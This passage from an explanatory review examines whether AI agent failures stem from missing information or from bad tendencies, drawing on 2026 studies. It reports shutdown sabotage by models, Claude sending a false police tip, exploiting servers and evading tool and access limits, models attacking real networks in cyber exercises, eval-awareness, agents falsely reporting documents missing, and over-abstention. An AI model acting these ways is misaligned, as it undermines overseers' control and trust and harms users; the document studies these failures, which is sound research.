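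That figure is probably too high. Two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can easily be right on a blurred map by coincidence. Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the true map and 82.5% on the decoded map, so the true map also explained its moves better. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single cell. Even a much lower figure would be a good reason to check whether the agent misread its situation before concluding that it chose badly.

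### A reference that sees only what the agent sees

Comparing an agent with an ideal player that knows everything mixes up the two kinds of failure, since the agent may do worse only because it sees less. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) avoids this by giving its reference policy the same observations as the agent. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions can go wrong, including demand, the port and the shipping canal. Each week the agent reads noisy signs of these conditions, writes down what it thinks is happening and places an order. Its skill is scored on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that ignores the signs and 1 matches the reference policy.

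Four models named 84 to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began. Their skill scores varied much more: 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models with negative scores would have done better on average by ignoring the signs. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

The models failed in opposite ways. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly recognised that the port was congested but ordered nothing. It had no stock left, and it treated 104 units in transit as ample supply even though some were behind the blocked port. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing freight rates for four weeks, flying goods in and ordering 80 units, although it sold about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. A test that measured only stockouts would have missed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure.

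An agent can name a problem without understanding it well, though. The reference policy is given the exact probability that congestion will last another week, while the agents get only a description in words. An agent that names the congestion but badly underestimates how long it will last lacks a fact it needs, yet Deb and Krishnan's score would count the resulting losses as bad decisions. A tester has to know which facts the agent needed before attributing its losses to bad decisions.

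### Asking for the facts and the action separately

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, study this problem on a much larger scale. They mainly test fast decision models, which score a supplied list of actions in one pass and write no text, so there is no reasoning to inspect. They compare seventeen fast systems with GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The 19,663 test states come mostly from simulated households, text games and customer-service policies. Each state contains a goal, the history so far, any rules and every allowed action.

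The model chooses the next action and answers factual questions about the same state, such as whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is holding, or whether an action is permitted. It answers each question without seeing the others or its answers to them. This gives four possible outcomes, shown here for GPT-6.1 and for JEV, a fast commercial model.

| Factual answers | Action | JEV | GPT-6.1 | What the outcome does not prove |
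|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 66.0% | 84.4% | That the model understood every relevant fact |
| All right | Wrong | 17.3% | 9.9% | That the fault lies only in the decision |
| Some wrong | Right | 10.4% | 4.0% | That the model took a shortcut, or that the missed fact mattered |
| Some wrong | Wrong | 6.4% | 1.7% | That the misreading caused the wrong action |

The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73 to 85% of the cases where they took a wrong action. GPT-6.1 had the highest share, and the other five are fast systems. Li and colleagues found that this share tends to rise with accuracy.

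This is less striking than it sounds, because GPT-6.1 answered every question correctly on 94% of states. Even if reading had no effect on its choices, 94% of its wrong actions would follow a correct reading. Comparing error rates is more useful. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly on 10.5% of the states it read correctly and on 29.9% of the others. If perfect reading lowered the second rate to the first, its overall error rate would fall only from 11.6% to 10.5%. For JEV, the same calculation gives a fall from 23.7% to 20.8%. The conclusion still holds, since better reading of these particular facts would remove only a small part of the errors.

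Misreading can still matter more than its share of errors suggests. In a text-based cooking game, 20% of the errors the fast systems made after misreading a fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of the errors they made after reading correctly.

Li and colleagues replayed the actions marked wrong in the simulators and found that many of those GPT-6.1 chose after reading the situation correctly were as good as the listed answer: 34% in the household tasks, 64% in a grid world and 96% in the cooking game. On customer-service states, 80% of GPT-6.1's errors came from replying to the customer or looking something up again when the answer key called for an action, typically one the customer had just confirmed. This looks like a tendency towards caution, which some companies might want.

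Other failures are harder to attribute to misreading. The researchers edited one field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different action. JEV and three other strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22 to 57% of cases.

All fourteen of the reasonably accurate fast systems also failed on the same 141 states, despite answering every factual question about them correctly. By chance, we would expect no such states. These may be hard decisions, but the result would be the same if the answer key were wrong or the questions left out a relevant fact.

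### When correct answers are enough to blame the decision

Suppose the refund agent correctly tells a tester the fare type and purchase date, then pays a refund it should have refused. If the airline also refunds insured tickets, those answers don't show that the agent chose badly, because it may have misread the insurance field. Two customers with the same fare and purchase date can require opposite decisions if only one is insured.

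Li and colleagues turn this into a test that needs no model. Take a group S of states that have the same goal and rules and the same correct answers to the questions. Let G(s) be the set of acceptable actions in state s. The questions are sufficient for the group if at least one action is acceptable in every state:

⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

G(s) is {refund} for one customer and {refuse} for the other. These sets have no action in common, so the questions fail the test. Adding a question about insurance would put the customers into different groups.

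Comparing states two at a time can miss a conflict among three. If the acceptable actions in three states are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each pair of states shares an action, but no action is acceptable in all three. In a small simulator, a program can check every state. With real customers, it can only search for counterexamples, and not finding one doesn't prove that the questions are sufficient. Passing the test shows that someone who knew the facts could have chosen correctly, not that the model used them.

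Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states, half about a household robot and half about a refund desk. Each state has four rules in order, and the agent must apply the first whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. The history establishes eight yes-or-no facts. Four decide which rule applies, and the other four are irrelevant but suggest other actions.

| Share of correct actions | From the history | From a list of the facts, without the history | From the history plus the model's own factual answers |
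|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model used here without its reasoning mode, almost always answered the factual questions correctly and applied the rules correctly to a list of facts. They often failed when they had to do both at once, which is a clear failure of use. Not all fast systems have this problem. Google's Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone.

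By contrast, the remaining errors of GPT-6.1, the reasoning model, were mostly misreadings on these states, the opposite of what the 85% figure would suggest. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Adding its own answers to the context barely helped, because they repeated its misreadings.

In the table, adding facts to the context repaired most of JEV's errors, even though those facts were already in the history and JEV could report them. Adding irrelevant facts in the same format lowered its accuracy to 75.1%, so extra text alone did not help. A repair from added facts normally suggests an informational failure, but a tester should first check whether the facts were already in the context.

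JEV made 251 errors. In 125, it applied a later rule whose condition was also true; in 103, it acted on an irrelevant fact; and in 23, it chose the default when a rule applied. When Cloudflare's Clef, another fast model, made errors, it mostly acted on irrelevant facts, and removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points. An inclination to act on any true fact that suggests an action is arguably a tendency, so some of these errors would be failures of tendency.

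### Combining the answers in code, or stating the next step

When the rules are explicit, a program can query the model about each fact separately and apply the rules itself. On the generated states, this produced the right action 99.6% of the time with JEV's answers and 100% with Clef's. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, reached 96.5%. For the refund desk, the model would report the fare type, the purchase time and the insurance status, and ordinary code would decide whether to pay, so any remaining errors would come from the model misreading those facts.

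Household tasks have no such list of rules. On 2,783 real benchmark states of all kinds, giving the models the correct answers to the original factual questions raised accuracy by at most about seven points for all but two systems. But those questions were not written to determine the action. Li and colleagues therefore took 644 household states and extracted the facts a planner would need, such as where the agent had seen each object and which places it had searched. They also extracted the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance.

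JEV chose correctly on 71.6% of these states. The planner's facts added 5.3 points, the sub-goal added 16.3, and the two together added 21.3. The sub-goal helped other strong systems much less, by about 6 points for Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6.1 was already right 95.3% of the time and gained less than one point.

The researchers derived each sub-goal from the correct actions, so stating it does part of the reasoning for the model, like telling the refund agent that a ticket is not refundable. JEV's gain therefore does not mean that it lacked information. On its own, JEV named the right sub-goal in only 66.8% of states, and its own facts and sub-goals together added 6.4 points. In 37% of its errors, it gave every fact and the sub-goal correctly when asked separately but still chose the wrong action.

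Giving an agent more facts can also make it choose worse. In states where the agent had seen one needed object but not another, a correct list of facts lowered Gemma's accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%. The list included places it had not yet visited, and Gemma went to search them instead of fetching the object it had already seen.

### Finding the cause in a log

After a failure in real use, an engineer may have only the log. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a tool that sorts failures in logs into ten types. The tool first turns the log into a graph of steps, recording the purpose, reasoning and action of each. It then runs a separate check for each type of failure, usually by giving a language model the relevant steps and a narrow question. Finally, it selects the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

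Two of the types separate missing information from unused information. Both checks begin at a step where the agent says it lacks something, and a language model then searches the earlier context for it. The label is "insufficient context" if the information is absent and "context miss" if it is there. For example, if an agent writes "I cannot find the refund policy", the label would be "insufficient context" if nobody supplied the policy and "context miss" if it was in the agent's instructions.

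A language model can reasonably be asked to search for a document, and a person can check the result. The definitions fit less well when the agent says nothing, as in version one of the refund case, where it pays without mentioning that it has no policy and so makes no claim to check. "Context miss" also covers an agent that reaches a firm conclusion without citing evidence. That could include an agent that notes the missing policy and then guesses, even though its problem is missing information.

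Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 logs, which they made by inserting failures into successful runs. It identified the type of failure in 42 to 46% of cases and the exact step in 28 to 35%, depending on the model it used. A language model asked in a single prompt to judge the whole log got the type right in 18 to 21%. AgentScope is a clear improvement, but it still got the type wrong in more than half of the logs, even though the faults were known and deliberate.

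Real logs can show several plausible faults. In one public example, human annotators blamed step 4, where a web agent had retrieved only a page of search results. Bi and colleagues gave more weight to later steps, where the agent kept clicking the same page without getting any new information. The run ended because a content filter caused an error.

An engineer can therefore use a label to find a step worth examining, but the label can't establish what caused the failure. If the label is "insufficient context", the engineer can add the missing policy at that step and rerun the agent from there several times. If the agent stops issuing the refund, the failure was informational. Versions three and four would probably both get the label "action mismatch", which AgentScope uses when an action contradicts the reasoning before it. The engineer would still need to rerun the agent with a calm customer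 to tell those two apart.

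## Unclear instructions, false beliefs and failure to ask

Giving an agent a fact it lacked and running it again can also show that behavior blamed on a bad tendency had another cause. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to the best-known example, in which language models interfered with their own shutdown.

### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had models solve easy maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer they were using. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

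One worry is that models that resist shutdown have something like a survival drive. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked the model both to answer all the problems and to comply with the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. They rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

| Instructions and timing | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
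|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Unclarified instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

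The 7% non-compliance rate overstates how much Gemini resisted shutdown. The researchers hadn't told it to allow the shutdown in that condition, and they counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even looking through files. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' rates aren't comparable.

The last row is the best evidence against a survival drive, because a model that avoided shutdown to survive would have the same reason to avoid it after finishing the maths. The row about being wiped is weaker evidence. Those runs also included the clear statement of priority, so they show only that any wish to survive was weaker than the instruction. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. The unfinished task seems to cause the behaviour, and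 Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), gives the same cause in its title.

It is less clear that the models lacked a fact. Some Gemini runs did fail for that reason. The model stopped acting altogether because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, and the clarified instructions corrected the misunderstanding. But even a mild version of Palisade's instructions included a request to allow the shutdown whether or not the task was finished. A competent reader could work out from that request that the shutdown took priority over the task. Stating the priority outright draws that conclusion for the model, as adding "this ticket is not refundable" does in the refund case.

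Palisade's tests with more explicit instructions also suggest that missing information is not the whole cause. One version replaced the polite request with an emphatic "must", and another added that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell but did not disappear. In the 2026 paper, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes subverted the shutdown, though rates differed greatly between models. Both the strength and the clarity of the instruction affected resistance. Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Missing information can't explain that difference, because the model has the same information in both cases.

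Both groups' results are consistent with a tendency to finish the assigned task, which a clear enough instruction can override in some models. They still disagree about how reassuring the instruction's effect is. Critics of the Google DeepMind reading argue that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so an agent can resist shutdown without an innate survival drive. If so, an instruction about shutdown would fix one symptom and leave other unwanted shortcuts in place. The reply is that a goal set in the prompt, where it can also be limited, is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. Neither group tested whether the instruction prevents other kinds of shortcut, and the Google DeepMind researchers did not present it as a general remedy. Even for shutdown, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

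### Mistaking the purpose of a test

Gemini may also have had a false belief about the shutdown message. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. In the smaller set of non-compliant runs with a warning, the figure was 89%. A model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle may infer that the user wants it to get around the shutdown. These percentages don't show that the belief caused the behaviour, because a model's written reasoning can include ideas that have no effect on its choice.

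Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, changed such beliefs directly. They studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, while giving it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

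The improvement is hard to interpret, because naming the purpose of a test also gives away some information about which action will pass. The decline is more informative, because a false belief about the test made the agent respond worse even though it still had the warning or restriction available.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world impact. The best documented is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

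Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Claude may have thought the form was practice material. If so, the failure was informational, and a sentence explaining that detectives read these tips might have prevented it. If Claude would have sent the tip even knowing this, it was willing to mislead the police to complete an exercise. A rule against submitting forms would probably prevent the tip in both cases, so rerunning the model with that rule can't show which one occurred. A tester would have to add the fact about the detectives and leave out the rule.

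Anthropic gave fewer details about the other three kinds of action, partly at the request of the organisations involved, so the causes of those actions are less certain.

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The belief to test is whether it thought the task gave it permission to do so.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. A missing fact is a less likely explanation here, since the barrier itself is a sign that the owner limits access.
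- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching webpages. It may have taken the limits for a fault. Telling it that they were deliberate and rerunning the task would test this.

Anthropic had already run similar tests on more serious incidents, in an assessment published in September 2026. In several cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. In the prompts, the models were told that there was no internet access, but not which systems were in scope. A configuration error had left the internet connection open, and the models attacked real systems. Researchers then reran three of the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence the models were given.

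| Model | What it took its situation to be | What happened with better evidence or a truer belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | With signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often |
| Internal research model | It was on a full replica of the internet | It stopped in the original run when it realised the truth, but continued in most reruns |
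| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation | With clearer hints it acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |

A false belief explains much of what Opus 4.7 did. It assumed it was allowed to attack the company because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. But it almost never checked this assumption, which suggests that a tendency also contributed.

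Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, so a true belief could change its action. But fresh copies of the model, shown each tool result without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task distorted its interpretation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The bias is a tendency that produces the false belief, so an engineer who tries to correct the belief with facts needs facts that allow only one interpretation.

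A model's own account of its beliefs is not enough to detect a false belief like this one. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept referring to a simulation, but it later wrote that it should not have relied on those statements alone. Follow-up questions also had problems, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The regret calculation in the previous section would also miss such a belief.

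In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a case without the configuration error, since the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 still took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, so an accidental connection can't fully explain its conduct.

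### Requirements the user never stated

Incomplete instructions are common in ordinary work. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out a requirement that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project.

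They then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the code, the records or its own experiments. The user's instruction covered at most two. In the paper's main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so an agent that only does what the user asked will charge customers twice.

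The eight strongest models met all five requirements in 61 to 83% of tasks when they had complete instructions. With the user's partial instructions, their success rates on the first submission were 53 to 67 percentage points lower, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64% to 11%. Success rates dropped even though the system prompt instructed the agents to treat the user's instruction as evidence, inspect the project and ask when necessary.

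Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts in which the agent had only partial instructions, and assigned each a main cause. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence about what the user wanted. The first five rows of the table add up to these 72.

| What the agent did | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Used a rule of its own in place of one the project documents | 25 |
| Ran a check that revealed the problem, but never fixed it | 21 |
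| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| Never ran the check that would have settled the question | 5 |
| Broke something that had been working | 4 |
| Broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

These 72 attempts don't all have the same kind of cause. In the 21 where a check revealed the problem, the evidence was in the agent's context, so the failure was one of use or tendency. In the five without a decisive check, the agent lacked the evidence because it had not looked for it. In the ten where the agent followed the user, the failure began with a false belief contained in the user's instruction. The largest group, in which agents invented rules, is the hardest to classify. An agent may invent a rule because it hasn't read the project's rule, or it may have read that rule and preferred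 its own. These agents defended their rules through repeated submissions, which makes a tendency more likely.

The audit also understates the problem for strong models because it included 18 attempts by small Qwen and Gemma models, and 14 of those attempts ended in breakdown. At least 68 of the other 82 attempts involved mishandled evidence.

User feedback helped only partly, because it described a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and left the agent to infer the rule. The strongest models fixed 45% of reported problems by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. They left the other 40% unfixed after both submissions, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when the complete instructions stated them. Much of this is a failure to infer the rule from the consequence, which the agent doesn't have to do when the instructions are complete.

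### Declaring a document missing without asking

The agents in those tasks could question the user, but the user did not know all the requirements. In other settings, someone does have the missing information and the agent fails to ask for it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines this failure in more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including 224 legal ones. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with documents that the others could not see, but it could list its colleagues and send them messages. In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to produce a document, and one to four specialists held some of the material it needed.

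One of the twenty failures they describe is a "confident false missing", in which an agent declares a document unavailable when a colleague it never contacted has it. In an antitrust case, the lead agent listed an expert report and a sales file as "not provided". One specialist had the report and another had the file, but the lead had contacted none of its three colleagues. In a case about a loan fee, the lead noted that the commitment letter was unavailable, though it could have obtained the letter with one message. A third lead wrote a zoning report without the text of the zoning rules, which its only colleague had.

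Shekkizhar et al. aimed to show which failures occur, not how often, so these cases don't establish a rate. The most relevant count concerns leads running on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 46 runs, such a lead sent no messages and never mentioned the colleagues on its list.

These agents lacked information because they had not asked for it. Giving the lead the commitment letter would repair that one document, so the failure is informational under the definitions used here. But the lead will have the same problem with the next missing letter unless its tendency not to ask is changed. Inability probably doesn't explain the failure, since another Codex lead noticed that its assignment mentioned eight attached documents, found only four, and asked a colleague about the rest.

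Whether leads contacted colleagues depended heavily on the wording of the assignment. They tended to do so when it named the documents those colleagues held, and to stay silent when it did not, even though the list of colleagues was available in both cases. Silent leads may therefore have a false belief about their colleagues. One Claude lead wrote that the others had "no role in this deliverable". Another saw no reason to share privileged legal work with colleagues who had not requested it. That concern is sensible, but a lead can ask for a document without sharing one.

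A tester could separate the two explanations by telling the lead that its colleagues may have relevant files, without naming any. If it then asks, it probably lacked a fact about its colleagues. If it still declares the documents missing, the tendency is the better explanation.

The usual scores would not reveal the problem, because they measure the quality of the finished document and not whether the lead asked for what it needed. The antitrust, loan and zoning documents scored 0.75, 0.74 and 0.91 out of 1. Training on such scores could reinforce the habit of not asking, much as rewarding guesses can discourage a model from admitting ignorance. A reader of the finished document also can't tell a false "not provided" from a deliberate lie without checking the logs.

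Agents can be wrong about their own abilities in the same way. In one test, only one member of a team could reach the web. After its standard browsing tool failed twice, it told its teammates that it had no access, without trying a second tool that would have worked, and the team scored zero. In another run, an agent in the same role used the second tool and found the answer. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check a teammate's factual claim, so a false report like this can stop a whole team from looking further.

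## Repairing a failure with a prompt

A prompt can give the model a fact, such as the 24-hour refund limit, or an instruction about how to behave, such as staying firm when a customer pleads. Many prompts include both, but neither can replace the other.

### Whether the supplied text is enough

Before blaming a model for a wrong answer, a tester needs to know whether the model's context could have supported the right one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. If a text says only that Ali lives in Paris, it isn't sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a weekend train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

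A tester can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues also used a cheaper model that read long contexts in pieces and accepted the whole context if any one piece was sufficient. This method would wrongly reject a context that had the customer's fare type in one piece and the refund rule in another.

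A sufficient text can still be false. In version two of the refund case, last year's policy is sufficient because it gives a clear answer, so the test would detect the missing policy in version one but not the outdated policy in version two.

Models from 2024 often guessed when the text was insufficient to answer the question. Retrieved documents made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is welcome, since the documents answered many of the questions. Even with insufficient text, the larger models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time, mostly because they already had the fact in their weights, so a model that always abstained in these cases would lose those correct answers.

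### An instruction against guessing

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked models three questions at once and gave them reference text that often covered only some of the questions. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether a 70% average is enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the questions that the text did not cover, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 90%.

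Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. This was a pilot with 30 cases and two fairly weak models, but the effect is very large. The added sentence contained nothing about admissions or visas, so it reduced the models' tendency to guess without giving them the missing information. The student now knows that the third answer is missing but still has to find it elsewhere.

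The remaining errors were less obvious. For example, where the text said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model might just answer "No". A stronger judge model found unsupported additions like this in 17% of Claude's answers to the covered parts and 19% of Llama's, even with the instruction.

The same kind of instruction can stop a model from answering questions it could otherwise answer when the search for documents fails. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model with no documents correctly answered about 84% of questions on well-known subjects. When told to answer only from the context and given three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. It could name Colin Kaepernick's team without documents, but after an unhelpful search it replied "Not enough information". *MuninAI* (2026) reports that three open models scored significantly lower with a fixed set of retrieved abstracts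 than with none. The two Qwen models often declined to answer because a value was missing from the abstracts.

Models sometimes abstain even when the text they are given is enough to answer the question. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 did so on about 26% of answerable questions, the highest rate reported, and Llama-3.1-8B on 21%. An engineer who adds an instruction to abstain should therefore also count the correct answers it removes.

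An instruction to abstain works much less well when the text is false than when it lacks the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion weights on the same questions with different passages. The prompt told them to abstain if the text did not contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When Setiawan replaced the right answer in a passage with a false one, such as "Anne Archer" for the singer Tami Lynn, they answered 42% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood.

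Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure to abstain. That seems harsh, because the prompt also told the models to use only the text. Without any text, they answered just 12% of these questions correctly, so they usually lacked the knowledge to recognize that the name was false, and an instruction can't provide that knowledge.

Setiawan also tried asking each question again without the passages and having the models abstain if the two answers conflicted. This reduced the answers based on false text to 13%. But the models then also abstained on half the questions they had answered correctly from true text, because the answer they recalled was often the wrong one.

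### When the text contradicts a stored fact

Supplying a fact repairs a false belief only if the model uses that fact instead of the belief. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with false sentences, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. When given one such sentence followed by a question about it, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98 to 99% of the time.

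GPT-5.5 and Claude were less likely to adopt the false sentence if they had already answered the question in an earlier turn. When it was then presented as a "new source", they switched to it for about 95% of obscure facts and 71 to 72% of well-known ones. An engineer who wants to correct an outdated fact should probably supply the correction before the model first answers.

Jeripity Venkata then put the false sentence in a document and changed only the instruction about which source to use.

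| Model | Followed the false document when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

The second instruction also told the models that the document might contain errors, so the request to use stored knowledge may not account for all of the change. A model that rejects the document can still answer incorrectly. With no document, the five models answered only 40 to 62% of the full question set correctly.

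*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text changed models' answers less readily for facts that change often than for facts that never change. Prompting may therefore work least well for the facts that most need updating.

The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model answers from memory or from context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, an older model, inserting about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the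 statement from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, a similar insertion lowered that share by up to 39 points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

### Steering a model towards or away from its context

If a model can choose between two answers, an engineer might change the choice without adding information. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, January 2026) tests this with a steering vector on three small models of one to two billion weights.

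To make the vector, they wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. For the question of which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica), one sentence places the ridge in the Americas. The other mentions the Americas in a remark about gardeners and heirloom seeds. Only the first sentence looks like an answer to the question. They recorded the activations on the false answer in each sentence and averaged them over thousands of examples from 27 kinds of fact:

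v = average activations in irrelevant sentences − average activations in relevant sentences

Adding v should make the model treat a relevant false statement as irrelevant and answer from memory. Subtracting v should make the model copy even from a sentence that doesn't answer the question.

Farahani and colleagues tested the vector only on questions where the model could give the true answer when the prompt contained no false statement, but copied the false answer when it did. Without steering, the models almost never gave the true answer after reading a convincing false statement. With the vector added at 30 times its original size in the best layer, Gemma2-2B gave the true answer in 66% of cases, T5Gemma-2B in about 74% and OLMo-2-1B in 25%. The vector did not contain the true answers, so the models must have recalled them from their weights.

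Making the models copy was easier than restoring recall. It only required scaling the vector to three times its size, worked from several positions in the prompt and barely affected fluency. Restoring recall required adding the vector to the false answer's tokens (the pieces of text the model processes), and it made the output noticeably less fluent.

This supports the view that trusting the context is a tendency separate from what the model knows, because both answers were available throughout and the intervention changed which one the model gave. But the vector may have worked partly by making the false answer hard to read, since attention to that word dropped sharply after steering in Gemma2-2B. Adding a random vector of the same size to the same word would test this. The vector may also have partly cancelled the prompt's instruction to copy an answer from the context if there was one.

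The near-universal copying in Jeripity Venkata's tests is better evidence of a stable inclination, because it appeared across 450 questions without any steering. Wording can reverse the preference in smaller models, so a tester should measure it with the prompts the agent will receive. For the refund agent, the tester should put the current policy in the context in its usual format and check whether the agent uses it instead of what it learned in training.

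### Asking for a manner of behaving

To compare prompts with steering vectors, a tester has to measure both how much the behaviour changes and how much the response suffers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, did this with two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts that the models had to work into their responses, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept (c), how well it followed the user's instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

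score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero, so a response that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the user's question scores zero.

Prompts averaged 0.894 and the best steering vector 0.543. A simple average-difference vector scored 0.239. Prompting also improved more with model size, reaching about 1.07 on the larger model, where the best vector scored at most 0.63. The fine-tuning methods averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. One of them, LoReFT, beat prompting in one of the four settings, by 0.701 to 0.698. LoReFT also works by changing activations, so whether prompting beat every activation-based method in all four settings depends on whether LoReFT is counted as one.

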